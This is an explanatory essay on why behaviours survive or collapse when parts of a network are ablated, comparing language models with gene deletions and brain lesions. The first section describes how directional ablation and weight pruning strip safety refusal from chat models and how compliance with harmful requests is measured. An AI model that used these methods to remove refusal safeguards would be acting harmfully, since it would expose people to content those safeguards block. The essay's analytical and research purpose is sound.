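# Why some trained behaviours survive targeted ablation and others collapse

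## What is a targeted ablation, and when has a behaviour survived one?

In a targeted ablation, an experimenter disables one chosen part of a trained neural network, leaves the rest unchanged, and records what the network can no longer do. Neuroscientists draw similar inferences from brain lesions, and geneticists from deleted genes.

Ablation is relevant to the safety of language models because developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and an ablation can show what that refusal depends on. A small ablation sometimes removes refusal without worsening the model's answers to ordinary questions, but in other cases refusal survives a much larger one. These results are hard to compare because "ablation" refers to several different operations and researchers do not all define survival in the same way.

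### How a transformer computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. To write a reply, the software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the transformer again.

Inside the network each token begins as a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. This running vector is the residual stream. It passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to it twice. The attention heads add information from earlier tokens: in "Anna lost her keys", a head might carry information about "Anna" to the position of "her". Then a feed-forward block, or MLP, works on each position separately. It contains thousands of neurons, each of which computes a single number from the stream and adds a fixed vector scaled by that number. If x is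 the stream at the start of a layer, then

x̃ = x + attention(x), and x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃),

where the attention term also draws on the streams of earlier tokens. After the last layer a normalisation step rescales the stream, and a final matrix turns it into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The probabilities follow from the scores.

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the final stream is the sum of the initial vector and every component's output (Rushing and Nanda, 2024, *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*). A component can be a whole layer, an attention head, a feed-forward block or a single neuron. An experimenter can delete one term from the sum and let the computation continue. Later layers read from the altered stream, so their outputs may change too, and the total effect of removing a component can differ from its direct effect on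 the output.

Even small models have many parts that could be removed. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examines models with two to four billion parameters, which have 234 to 1,188 heads and feed-forward blocks and 229,376 to 350,208 neurons.

Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that define its heads and neurons, until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. The resulting model can continue almost any document but doesn't reliably answer questions. Developers then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of example conversations, and often on judgements about which of two replies is better. Safety training mostly happens in these later stages. A trained safety behaviour is a disposition that developers train into the model to prevent harm. The main example is selective refusal,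 where the model declines to help with a fraud but still helps with a tax return. A model that declined everything would have lost this behaviour too.

### Ways of removing a part

The crudest way to disable a component is zero ablation, which replaces its output with zeros. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over a reference set of texts. Resample ablation substitutes the component's output on a different text.

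The choice of ablation method can change the result. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) gives an example, which it credits to the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. Suppose a head adds 100 to the stream whatever the input, and later layers have adapted to that 100 during training. Zero ablation removes it, and performance may drop sharply even though the head carried no information about the text. Mean ablation replaces 100 with 100, so performance doesn't change. Mean and resample ablation delete what varies from text to text and keep what is constant. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) counts this as an advantage because it keeps the network close to its usual range of activity. Zero ablation can push later components into states that never occurred in training. For one head of the small model Pythia-160M, Rushing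 and Nanda found cases where the head had been supporting the correct token, yet zero ablation raised that token's score because the normalisation step rescaled everything else.

The gentler methods also have drawbacks. Resample ablation is noisy because the outcome depends on which other text supplies the replacement, so *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) drew replacements from 15 alternative prompts. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) used only zero ablation, partly because the practical versions of mean ablation hardly distinguished one group of heads from another. It therefore treats a large drop in performance only as evidence that complete removal is harmful.

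Weight pruning works on the weights themselves and sets selected ones to zero for good, whatever the input.

Directional ablation ignores the boundaries between components. It removes from the residual stream whatever lies along one chosen direction, no matter which head or neuron wrote it. Let h be the stream at some point and r a vector of length one. The dot product h·r measures how far h extends along r, and the ablation subtracts exactly that much:

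h′ = h − (h·r)r.

If h = (3, 4) and r = (1, 0), then h·r = 3 and h′ = (3, 4) − (3, 0) = (0, 4), so the ablation removes the first number and leaves the second intact. If r = (0.6, 0.8) instead, then h·r = 5 and h′ = (0, 0), so nothing remains. Even in a space with thousands of dimensions, the damage from removing one direction depends on how much of the network's activity lies along it. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used this operation to study refusal in 13 open chat models.

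### Measuring refusal

After an ablation, the experimenter gives the model a set of harmful requests, and a judge decides whether each reply complies. The harmful compliance rate is the share of replies judged to comply. Most papers call it the attack success rate, a name that comes from research on jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's refusals).

The judge is nearly always a program. The oldest kind searches the reply for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts every reply without one as compliance. Others are language models that classify the content as harmful or safe. A stricter kind follows a rubric. Under the one reproduced in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), the judge checks whether the model refused, then rates how convincing and specific its answer was. A reply can neither refuse nor help. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces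 via RFM-AGOP*, asks how to grade a reply to a request for bomb-making instructions that names soap as the main ingredient.

### Persistence, selective collapse and general damage

An ablation can leave refusal in place, remove it while preserving the model's other abilities, or damage the whole model, including refusal. Only the second outcome shows that refusal depended on the removed part in a way that the other abilities did not.

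Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, produced both selective and general damage in one model, Llama-2 7B chat. When they pruned weights that mattered for refusal but little for ordinary tasks, removing under 3% brought the harmful compliance rate close to 100%, while average accuracy on six standard tests stayed above 0.5, against 0.58 for the intact model. When they pruned the weights that scored highest for safety, without sparing those that ordinary tasks also needed, refusal vanished again but accuracy fell to about 0.35. Guessing would score about 0.375, because three of the tests offer two answers and three offer roughly four. The second model had therefore lost nearly everything those tests measure, so its failure to refuse is not evidence about refusal in particular. The selective result is also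 less clean than the compliance rate suggests, since a fall from 0.58 to 0.5 would remove a good part of the margin above guessing. Some of their other edits did better, including one that kept accuracy at 0.58 with a compliance rate of 71%.

Wei and colleagues suggest that a model that can no longer write grammatically also loses its safety mechanism. But their judge only matched phrases, so it could not tell such a model from a compliant one. *REFLECTOR* (2026) criticises keyword judges in general for counting noise such as "####" as a successful attack. A classifier that looks for harmful content would probably label the same string safe, which could be mistaken for evidence that the safeguard had held. Garbled output belongs in a separate category, because refusal survives only if the model still recognises and declines harmful requests, and an ablation removes it cleanly only if the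 model can still answer.

Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, gave it one, listing "garbled" beside "true refusal" and "accurate" among eight possible verdicts. Frank's subject was political censorship, which is a different trained behaviour from safety refusal, but one of the experiments shows how the outcomes can follow one another. Frank subtracted a single direction from the stream of Qwen3-8B at rising strength. At the lowest strength most refusals persisted, at a middle strength they disappeared, and at the highest the text lost coherence. An experimenter who had tried only one strength could have reported any of the three. (By the formula Frank gives, every strength tried was above one. That does more than remove the component along the direction: it reverses its sign and, at strengths above 2, enlarges it as well. With h = (3, 4) and r = (1, 0), a strength of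 2 gives (−3, 4) and a strength of 5 gives (−12, 4).)

A behaviour's survival also needs scrutiny, because most ablations have very little effect. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes an early study of the language model BERT in which most of the 144 heads contributed minimally to performance. If refusal survives the removal of a head that contributes little, that is not evidence that refusal is robust. Survival is informative when separate evidence shows that the removed part could produce the behaviour. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, had such evidence for a version of Llama-3 8B that they had trained to resist ablation. Adding some of the ten directions they had identified to the residual stream, one at a time, made the model refuse harmless requests. Removing all ten together raised harmful compliance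 only from 0% to 1%.

### The controls a fair test needs

A test therefore needs to measure capability before and after the ablation. Arditi and colleagues used several benchmarks. In Llama-3 70B, removing one direction lowered the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 79.9 to 79.8, and the score on grade-school mathematics from 91.2 to 90.8. The score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, fell from 61.8 to 59.5, and it fell in their other models too. They point out that its questions about misinformation and stereotypes are close to the topics that models refuse, which makes it a poor measure of unrelated abilities. Coalson and Hong also counted how often their models complied with harmless requests, including some that only sounded dangerous. Without that count, a model that refuses every request would appear to have kept its refusal behaviour intact.

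The other control is a random ablation of equal size. Any ablation removes some capacity, and a weak model may become more compliant just because it is damaged. Winninger removed random directions from several Qwen3 models. In the 8B and 14B versions, refusal rates did not change even with ten directions removed. In the 1.7B version, harmful compliance rose from 22% to 45%, so without this control we would have credited the chosen direction with an effect that removing random directions can partly produce.

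Equal size means more than an equal count. Li and Subramani draw their random set from outside the suspected one and match it in the number and type of components. They then define the necessity of the suspected set as

(accuracy after the random ablation − accuracy after the targeted one) ÷ original accuracy.

If a model scores 80% intact, 70% after the random ablation and 30% after the targeted one, the necessity is 0.5. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) matched its random neurons to the safety neurons layer by layer in an experiment that transplanted neurons between models.

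Ablating part of a model can affect the target behaviour more than ablating random parts does, but also damage other capabilities. In *When Thinking Backfires*, whose models included Qwen3-4B and Mistral-7B, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) zeroed a set of neurons associated with refusal. The rate of harmful answers rose by 13.26% on average, whereas it fell by 2.19% when they zeroed an equal number of random neurons. But accuracy in mathematics dropped by 18.19%, compared with 7.32% for the random neurons.

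As a further check, Li and Subramani also removed the parts that serve a different task. They studied six tasks, such as addition and question answering, but not refusal. When they removed heads and feed-forward blocks chosen by one of their two selection methods, removing a task's own set lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's set. With single neurons, the gap was 29.4 points. A set of heads can look essential to one task because every task needs it.

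### Survival relative to what

A claim that refusal survived is incomplete until it names the part removed, the amount, the prompts and the judge.

The choice of which part to ablate matters because refusal could easily survive one kind of ablation and not another. Removing one attention head that writes along a direction leaves other heads able to write along it, whereas directional ablation removes that direction from every head's output and leaves the rest unchanged.

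Whether refusal "survives" an ablation can depend on how many directions the experimenter removes. In Winninger's results for Qwen3 8B, harmful compliance rose from 0% in the intact model to 20% after the removal of one chosen direction, 62% after three and 73% after five. Removing more directions can also affect the model's other abilities. In the 14B model, compliance reached only 19% after five removals, and the MMLU score dropped for reasons Winninger could not explain. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) greys out some of its results for the removal of three or five directions because the replies had begun to lose coherence.

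Whether refusal survives an ablation can depend on the prompt. Models decline some requests for reasons other than danger, such as an incomplete question or a task they cannot do. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) reports that removing a direction derived from safety refusals made those refusals collapse, yet the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the non-safety cases. The system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, can matter even more. After the same edit, Arditi and colleagues measured a harmful compliance rate of 22.6% in Llama-2 7B with its default system prompt and 79.9% without it. In Qwen 7B, the rates were 79.2% with the system prompt and 74.8% without it. The wording of the Llama prompt, which contains explicit safety guidelines, did not seem to account for the whole difference.

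*Escaping Alignment* (2026) had two automated judges score the same 12 million replies from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an unablated model. One rated 0.3% of them unsafe and the other 4.4%. Switching judges between the "before" and "after" measurements could therefore produce an apparent effect even without an ablation. Judges can also err consistently in one direction. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) found that many existing judges rated jailbreaks as far more successful than human raters did, partly because the jailbreaks that got past safety training also tended to make the model less capable.

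## Why can so many genes be deleted with little effect?

When geneticists began to delete genes systematically, long before anyone ablated a language model, they found that most deletions did little visible harm. A cell may survive a deletion because it wasn't using the gene, or because something else took over the gene's function. Geneticists can't tell these cases apart by deleting one gene and watching the cell grow, so they have needed other experiments.

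### Most yeast genes are dispensable in the laboratory

The fullest survey comes from baker's yeast, which has about 6,000 genes. In 2002 a consortium of laboratories released a collection of yeast strains that each lack one gene. *A comprehensive overview of yeast libraries* explains that nobody knew beforehand which deletions would be lethal, so the consortium started with cells that carry two copies of every gene and deleted one copy of the gene being tested. They then made these cells form spores, which inherit only one copy of each gene. If the spores without the tested gene could not grow, the gene counted as essential. In rich glucose medium 1,105 genes were essential, so yeast can lose any one of roughly 80% of its genes and live.

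That list of essential genes covers only one laboratory strain. *Protocol for mapping gene essentiality changes in yeast* describes a study of about 800 of those genes in 18 natural strains, which found 39 that were essential in some strains but not in others.

The list of dispensable genes also comes from tests in one comfortable environment. For *The chemical genomic portrait of yeast* (2008), researchers grew the deletion strains in 1,144 assays, many of them with a toxic chemical or some other stress, and 97% of the deletions affected growth in at least one. Turco, Chang and colleagues later pooled 14,495 published screens in *Global analysis of the yeast knockout phenome* (2023). Almost every deletion had at least one strong effect, meaning a result more than three standard deviations from the typical mutant's.

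Across thousands of screens, a gene can easily show a strong effect in at least one by chance. If the results followed a bell curve, about 0.27% of them would count as strong by chance, and the median gene had strong effects in only 0.6% of its screens. Some of the effects are certainly real. Turco and colleagues compared eight independent screens for growth on glycerol, which yeast can use only if it can respire. On average, 71% of the mutants that were defective in any one screen were defective in at least five of the eight. The genes for making the amino acid tryptophan had strong effects in 12.5% of screens, and nearly all of these effects were sensitivities to chemicals. A yeast cell that cannot make tryptophan can still import it, so the deletion can look harmless. Turco and colleagues suspect that the chemicals interfere with this supply.

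Félix and Wagner (2008) stress in *Robustness and evolution* that any claim of robustness should name the disturbance the trait withstands. A claim about a gene deletion therefore has to include the growth medium, much as a claim about an ablated model has to include the prompts.

### Spare copies and alternative routes

In *Large-scale 13C-flux analysis reveals mechanistic principles of metabolic network robustness to null mutations in yeast*, Blank, Kuepfer and Sauer (2005) estimated that only 339 of yeast's 745 distinct metabolic reactions run when the cell lives on glucose. A cell that loses a gene for one of the inactive reactions has nothing to compensate for. Blank and colleagues call this the main reason so many metabolic genes appear dispensable, and they don't count it as robustness.

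There are two rival explanations for why deleting a gene that is in use can have little effect. One is redundancy, where a second gene, usually a duplicate of the first, makes a protein that does the same job. The other is distributed robustness, where many different parts contribute to a function and the remaining ones adjust after a loss, although none of them is a spare copy. The biologist Andreas Wagner argued in a Santa Fe Institute working paper that distributed robustness matters at least as much as redundancy across the genome. He drew on large deletion studies and on how the functions of duplicate genes diverge.

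Blank and colleagues tested whether yeast compensates for a deleted gene by using a duplicate enzyme or by sending carbon through other reactions. They fed the yeast glucose containing a heavy form of carbon, then measured where the heavy atoms ended up in the cell's amino acids, which reveals the routes the carbon took. If a duplicate enzyme replaces the missing one, the reaction continues and the routes stay the same, whereas rerouting the carbon changes the pattern. They deleted 38 genes one at a time, and 37 of the mutants grew.

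One of these mutants lacked ZWF1, the gene for the first enzyme in the pentose phosphate pathway. That pathway supplies the cell with certain building blocks and with NADPH, a molecule that many building reactions consume. The mutant made the building blocks by running a different branch of the pathway in reverse, and it increased the flow through an unrelated enzyme that also produces NADPH. Even with both adjustments, it grew noticeably more slowly than normal yeast.

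Among the mutants whose reactions could potentially be bypassed, duplicate enzymes accounted for about two thirds of the bypasses and alternative pathways for one third. Blank and colleagues then extended the count to all 367 genes behind the active reactions. The cells survived 227 of those deletions, and the researchers attributed about 75% of these survivals to duplicates and 25% to alternative pathways. Much of that 75% is inferred. For 114 of the duplicates, a computer model of the metabolism had found no other route, so Blank and colleagues concluded that the duplicate must be compensating for the deleted gene.

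Biologists and neuroscientists use the word degeneracy for structurally different parts that can produce the same result. In *Networked buffering*, Whitacre and Bender (2010) show how partial overlap could protect a system better than exact copies. Suppose some parts can do jobs X and Y, and others can do Y and Z. If too few parts are doing Z, parts of the second kind can switch from Y to Z, and parts of the first kind can switch from X to Y to replace them. Spare capacity for X then supports Z, even though no single part can do both. With exact copies, spare capacity stays inside its own group. In their simulations of proteins binding to targets, systems with partial overlap withstood more combinations of deletions than systems of pure copies, and the advantage grew with the size of the system. A simulation can't establish whether living cells get much of their robustness this way.

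### Deleting two genes at once

If gene B can compensate for the loss of gene A, deleting either one alone should have little effect, but deleting both should have a large one. Two deletions are synthetically lethal when a cell survives either one alone but dies when it has both. In a milder form, called synthetic sickness, the double mutant survives but grows more poorly than expected.

"Worse than expected" requires a prediction. Let W be a strain's fitness, here its growth rate as a fraction of the normal strain's. The interaction score ε is the observed fitness of the double mutant minus the product of the two single-mutant fitnesses:

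ε = W_AB − (W_A × W_B).

Suppose two single mutants each grow at 0.9 of the normal rate. If the deletions act independently, the second reduces the remaining growth by a tenth, so the double mutant should grow at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The score is its actual growth minus this prediction. A double mutant that grows at 0.81 scores 0, one that grows at 0.6 scores −0.21, and a dead one scores −0.81. Scores can also be positive if both genes serve one pathway. Once the first deletion has shut that pathway down, the second may not slow growth any further, in which case the double mutant grows at 0.9 and scores +0.09.

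In 2016 Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues reported in *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function* on about 23 million double mutants of yeast, covering some 90% of its genes. They found about 550,000 negative interactions and 350,000 positive ones. Among statistically significant interactions with scores above 0.08 or below −0.08, the average gene had about 100 negative interactions, or 2% of the genes they tested it against, and about 65 positive ones. Deleting an essential gene kills the strain, so for those genes they used mutant versions that still partly work at a suitable temperature. Essential genes had about five times as many interactions as nonessential genes.

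Not all of the map's 550,000 negative interactions are cases of one gene backing up another. An interaction with a score of −0.08 is only a tenth as strong as the lethal one in the example above. Two damaged genes can also interact when neither covers for the other. Among pairs of essential genes whose proteins belong to the same complex, 63% had a negative interaction. Costanzo and colleagues take this as a sign that a cell tolerates one partial fault in an essential complex much better than two.

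The map will also miss some backups, because it tests genes in pairs and a gene may have more than one spare. Costanzo and colleagues point to a family of transporter genes with so much overlap that its members show unusually few interactions. El-Brolosy and Stainier (2017), in *Genetic compensation*, describe an example from mice, which have three cyclin D genes that help drive cell division. A mouse that lacks one has minimal defects. In a mouse that lacks two, the third becomes more active, and damage appears only in tissues where it does not. Researchers who ablate several components of a language model together could likewise overlook a backup they left intact.

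### How much do duplicates explain?

Ihmels, Collins and colleagues (2007), in *Backup without redundancy*, used double mutants to measure what duplicate genes contribute. Their data from earlier, smaller interaction maps included 300 yeast genes with no duplicate and 90 with exactly one. Deletion had little or no effect for 67% of the genes with a duplicate and 47% of those without. If the two groups had behaved alike, about 42 of the 90 would have been dispensable, but 59 were, an excess of 17. The same number, 17 of the 59, had a strong negative interaction with their own duplicate.

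The match is good evidence that duplicates in this sample are dispensable more often than single genes because a copy backs them up. The other 42 were dispensable for some other reason, as many single genes are. Ihmels and colleagues estimate that duplicates account for about 25% of yeast's overall robustness, near the bottom of the range of earlier estimates, about 20% to 60%.

Duplicate genes account for 75% of the tolerance to gene deletion in one study and 25% in another. I think this is mostly because the two percentages have different denominators.

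Blank and colleagues excluded idle genes before counting, and more than half of the remaining genes had duplicates. Ihmels and colleagues counted every gene whose loss does little harm, whatever the reason. They also used a different standard of proof. Blank and colleagues credited a duplicate whenever they found no other route in their model, while Ihmels and colleagues required a double mutant that grew poorly.

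A gene's duplicate is an unusually good place to look for a backup, even though most synthetic sick or lethal pairs are not duplicates. Peng, Lin and colleagues (2012), in *Feature Identification of Compensatory Gene Pairs without Sequence Homology in Yeast*, cite a count of 10,819 such pairs, of which only 2.5% were duplicates and 35.7% belonged to redundant pathways. Li, Yuan and Zhang (2010), in *The Cellular Robustness by Genetic Redundancy in Budding Yeast*, found a negative interaction in 39.5% of the duplicate pairs that arose when an ancestor of yeast doubled its whole genome, in 18.4% of the pairs from smaller duplications, and in about 7% of random pairs. Both results can be true because six thousand genes form almost 18 million pairs, of which only a thousand or so are clear duplicates.

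Worms show a similar pattern. *Duplicate genes and robustness to transient gene knockouts in Caenorhabditis elegans* (Conant) reports on an experiment that temporarily silenced more than 13,000 genes. Silencing had no detectable effect for 96% of the duplicated genes, but also for 88.7% of the single-copy genes, which had no duplicate to compensate.

In mice, duplicate genes at first seemed no easier to lose than single genes. Su, Wang and Gu (2014), in *Effect of Duplicate Genes on Mouse Genetic Robustness*, found that 46.3% of the duplicates in the mouse knockout records were essential, compared with 44.8% of single genes. Some researchers had concluded from similar earlier figures that duplicates hardly compensate for each other's loss in mice. Others proposed that they do, but that the more important genes tended to be duplicated during mouse evolution, so the two effects cancel out.

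Su and colleagues attribute much of the result to which genes researchers chose to delete. Duplicates less than 100 million years old make up 19.6% of the duplicates in the mouse genome but only 1.4% of those in the knockout records, perhaps because laboratories avoided experiments that would probably show nothing. About 23% of duplicates that arose after the mammals diversified were essential, compared with 54% of those older than 700 million years, which is higher than the share for single genes. But after correcting for the missing young duplicates, Su and colleagues estimated that 41.7% of all duplicates were essential, which did not differ significantly from the 44.8% for single genes. The evidence for backup among young duplicates is fairly convincing, but the average over the whole genome still shows little benefit, and Su and colleagues accept that this may be partly because old duplicates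 are more important.

### Why a deleted gene can do less damage than a silenced one

A knockout changes the DNA so that a gene no longer works. A knockdown leaves the gene in place and reduces its product, often by blocking or destroying the messenger RNA (mRNA) that carries the gene's instructions to the cell's protein-making machinery. Quite often a knockout does less harm than a knockdown, even though it disables the gene more completely.

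El-Brolosy and Stainier review a zebrafish study by Rossi and colleagues of *egfl7*, a gene active in blood vessels. Knocking down the gene caused severe vascular defects, yet most fish with a mutated *egfl7* had no obvious defects. To test whether the knockdown chemical's toxicity explained the difference, Rossi and colleagues injected it into the mutants, which had no working *egfl7* for it to block. The mutants showed little or no vascular damage, which ruled out toxicity as the explanation. Unlike the knockdown fish, the mutants had increased activity in related genes, the emilins, which could at least partly make up for the loss.

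A cell can increase a backup gene's activity because the missing protein used to hold it down. Mice without the ribosomal protein Rpl22 make more of its close relative for this reason. In such cases, a knockdown should also increase the backup's activity. In transcriptional adaptation, the mutation or the faulty mRNA made from it triggers the increase, rather than the loss of the protein. Experiments on the gene for β-actin, a protein in the cell's internal skeleton, distinguish between the two mechanisms. Mouse cells with a mutated β-actin gene increased the activity of the γ-actin gene and kept it high even after researchers restored β-actin.

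In 2017 El-Brolosy and Stainier could only list candidate triggers for the activation of related genes. One was the damage to the DNA, which might loosen the packing of those genes. Another was the breakdown of the mutant mRNA. Cells destroy mRNAs that contain a premature stop signal, and the fragments might help switch on genes with a similar sequence. Two mutations in a single zebrafish gene provided a clue. The mutation that caused more mRNA breakdown did less harm, and the harm increased when researchers suppressed the breakdown. In 2019 El-Brolosy, Stainier and others found that mutants that made no mRNA from the damaged gene did not activate the related genes, which supports mRNA breakdown as the trigger.

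Knockouts and knockdowns can therefore give different results about a gene's importance, even though both remove its product. A knockout measures what the organism can do after adjusting to the loss of the gene, while a knockdown comes closer to measuring what the gene was doing.

Given more time, organisms can also adjust by evolving. *Beyond Mendel* (Tautz, Pallares and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 180 yeast strains, each measurably weakened by a deletion. About two thirds regained nearly normal fitness as they accumulated helpful mutations elsewhere in the genome. Such mutations could distort the deletion surveys if a strain recovers before anyone tests it. However, Turco and colleagues estimate that these mutations raise the risk of assigning a gene the wrong function by no more than 3%.

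### Why an unused copy tends to decay

Natural selection removes a harmful mutation because its carriers leave fewer offspring. Right after a duplication, a cell has two identical copies of a gene, and a mutation that breaks one does no harm while the other works. Carriers of this mutation reproduce as well as non-carriers, so it can spread by chance. Over many generations, further mutations accumulate in the same way until one copy no longer works and the cell has no backup.

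Su and colleagues describe the process with a formula for the probability that a duplicate gene is essential:

P = (1 − g)(1 − e^(−λt)).

Here t is the time since the duplication, λ is the rate at which duplicates lose the ability to compensate for each other, and g is the probability that the rest of the network can compensate for the loss. At t = 0 the exponential term equals 1, so P = 0 and neither copy is essential. As t grows, the exponential shrinks towards 0 and P rises towards 1 − g, the value for a gene with no duplicate. With g = 0.55, P would be 22.5% when half the duplicates had stopped compensating, and it would level off at 45%. Su and colleagues found 54% for the oldest mouse duplicates, which the formula can produce only if g is lower for those genes. They suggest that some old duplicates took on new functions that the existing network could not buffer.

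Li and colleagues found signs of the same decay in yeast. Among the ten interacting pairs from small duplications that were young enough to date, older pairs interacted more weakly, with a correlation of 0.85, though ten pairs is a small sample. The decay is far from complete, since by their counts about 16% of the old pairs from small duplications still buffered each other, compared with about 31% of the younger ones.

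Trained networks are partly similar. Training adjusts each weight according to its effect on the network's errors, so it does nothing to maintain a component that never affects the output during training. But the weights stay fixed once training stops, so an unused backup in a finished model will not decay unless someone trains the model again.

Selection can preserve a backup if each gene also has a function of its own. Suppose gene A performs functions 1 and 2, and gene B performs functions 2 and 3. A cell that loses A loses function 1, and a cell that loses B loses function 3, so selection maintains both genes, and their overlap in function 2 survives as a by-product. The duplicates that Ihmels and colleagues studied fit this description. Even those that covered for each other in rich medium had many negative interactions with other genes, whereas a fully redundant gene would have interacted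 only with its duplicate. Deleting one of them also did measurable harm in some other environments.

Ihmels and colleagues called this "backup without redundancy" because the two genes' overall patterns of interaction were so different, but Li and colleagues object to the phrase. They scored each pair by its most similar known functions, ignoring the functions that had diverged. This score was better than their other measures at predicting which pairs would buffer each other. The disagreement is partly about words, since two genes can share one specific function and differ in everything else. The old pairs that still buffered each other tended to have changed function slowly, to belong to the same protein complexes and to share interaction partners. Li and colleagues conclude that selection has kept these pairs' shared functions stable.

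Dean, Davis and colleagues (2008), in *Pervasive and Persistent Redundancy among Duplicated Genes in Yeast*, think that redundancy lasts longer than the theory of decay implies. They found high levels of it among both kinds of yeast duplicate and argue that duplicates often fail to become like single genes even after very long periods. They saw no evidence that a pair contributes substantially more to fitness in rich medium than its single ancestor did, which counts against the idea that selection keeps both copies because two genes make more product than one. This does not rule out benefits in other environments, where Ihmels and colleagues found separate roles for the two copies.

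The same question applies to alternative pathways, but the answer is less clear. The weakened yeast strains that recovered did so through mutations in other genes, often in networks with no obvious relation to the missing gene. Tautz and colleagues consider the possibility that cells contain backup networks left over from earlier evolution, but they point out that nobody knows how such networks would last if natural populations rarely used them.

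## Why do some brain functions survive a lesion?

Neurologists were drawing conclusions from damaged brains long before geneticists could delete a gene, and they ran into the same puzzle. Some injuries destroy one ability and spare the rest, while others leave no detectable lasting deficit. Brains add a complication, because they may work quite differently a week after an injury than in the first hour.

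### Place or amount

In 1861 the French physician Paul Broca examined the brain of a patient named Leborgne, who for years had said little more than the syllable "tan" but seemed to understand speech. Broca found damage in the lower part of the left frontal lobe. After seeing more such patients, he argued that people need this region to produce speech. Neurologists use the term localisation for the idea that particular functions depend on particular parts of the brain.

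*A robust role for motor cortex* (Lopes, Nogueira and colleagues, 2023) recounts how two physiologists debated whether brain functions are localised at a medical congress in London in 1881. Friedrich Goltz exhibited a dog that could walk and avoid obstacles despite large lesions of its cortex, the brain's outer layer. David Ferrier exhibited a monkey with a small lesion in the motor cortex, a region where weak electric currents evoke movements. The monkey had lost most use of the opposite side of its body. Goltz's lesions were smaller than expected, and Ferrier won the debate. But Ferrier had also warned against generalising from dogs to other animals, and later work supported this warning. Damage to the motor cortex is devastating in humans, while monkeys regain most movements except fine control of the fingers, and rats lose even less.

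In the 1920s the American psychologist Karl Lashley removed varying amounts of cortex from rats and tested them in mazes. Rats that lost more cortex made more errors, and which part they lost mattered much less, a pattern Lashley called mass action.

A selective deficit, such as Leborgne's, is evidence that something in the damaged area was necessary for the lost ability. It doesn't show that the area performs the whole function, and natural injuries rarely have neat borders. When researchers scanned Leborgne's preserved brain in 2007, they found much deeper damage than Broca had described, some of it to fibres that connect distant regions. The case for localisation is stronger when one patient loses speech but keeps, for example, face recognition, and another shows the reverse, because the two deficits can't then be explained by one ability simply being more fragile. Li and Subramani use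 similar reasoning when they test a language model by removing another task's components.

Lashley's result suggests that many regions contribute to running a maze, but it does not show that they all contribute the same thing. As the psychologist Walter Hunter objected, a rat can find its way by sight, touch, smell and the feel of its own movements. If each sense depends on its own area, a larger lesion removes more of these areas, and errors rise with the amount of damage even though every area is specialised.

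### Different structures that can do the same job

The maze-running rat has several different means to the same end, an example of degeneracy. Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally, in *Degeneracy and Complexity in Biological Systems* (2001), argued that degeneracy is common at every level of biology, from the genetic code to the brain. Cathy Price and Karl Friston applied this idea to lesion studies in *Degeneracy and Cognitive Anatomy* (2002). If either of two brain systems can support a task, a patient who loses one may perform normally, and a neurologist could wrongly conclude that the lost system played no part in the task. Price and Friston therefore wanted to combine lesion studies with brain imaging, which can show what the patient is using instead.

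*Methods matter*, a primer on lesion techniques, describes two structures that control rapid eye movements: the frontal eye field in the cortex and the superior colliculus in the midbrain. Both connect directly to the circuits that move the eyes, and electrically stimulating either one makes the eyes move. An animal that permanently loses one of them has only a brief deficit, but an animal that loses both has a lasting one. A similar pattern between two genes is called a synthetic interaction.

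In *The role of forelimb motor cortex areas in goal directed action*, Morandell and Huber (2017) looked for such an interaction in mice. A vibration told the mouse whether to push or pull a joystick, and it then had to wait one second before moving. They used light to silence two areas of motor cortex, separately or together. During the vibration, silencing either area made the mice choose the wrong direction more often. During the wait, silencing one area had no statistically significant effect on the choice, but silencing both lowered the mice's discrimination score from about 2.1 to 0.9, where 0 means guessing. Morandell and Huber suggest that the two areas are partly redundant. However, they tested only nine mice, five of them with both areas silenced. Silencing either area alone during the wait also had a weaker effect in the same direction, so two small losses that add up could explain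 the result almost as well.

The evidence is clearer for the premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements, because experimenters recorded its activity as well as the animals' behaviour. They silenced a large part of it in one hemisphere while mice were planning a movement. The network quickly restored the pattern of activity that drives the coming movement, using information from the other hemisphere. It did not do so after they silenced both sides. Each hemisphere could still maintain its own planning activity when they cut the fibres that join the two, so each had a working copy of that activity and normally corrected the other.

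A substitute can also become active without preserving the behaviour. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* describes an experiment in which researchers silenced hippocampal cells that had been active while animals were in a place they associated with cocaine. Other cells that had been quiet then became active and formed a different map of the place, but the animals no longer preferred that place.

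### When sudden silencing does more harm than removal

In *Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing*, Kawai, Markman and colleagues (2015) trained rats to press a lever twice with a precise pause between the presses. Each rat developed its own sequence of movements. The researchers then destroyed the motor cortex, and on the first day back in training the rats performed the same movements as before, with no discernible loss. Rats that lost their motor cortex before training never learned such a sequence. According to Harvard Gazette's *Creatures of habit* (2015), Bence Ölveczky, who led the work, had assumed like nearly everyone else that learned movements originate in the motor cortex.

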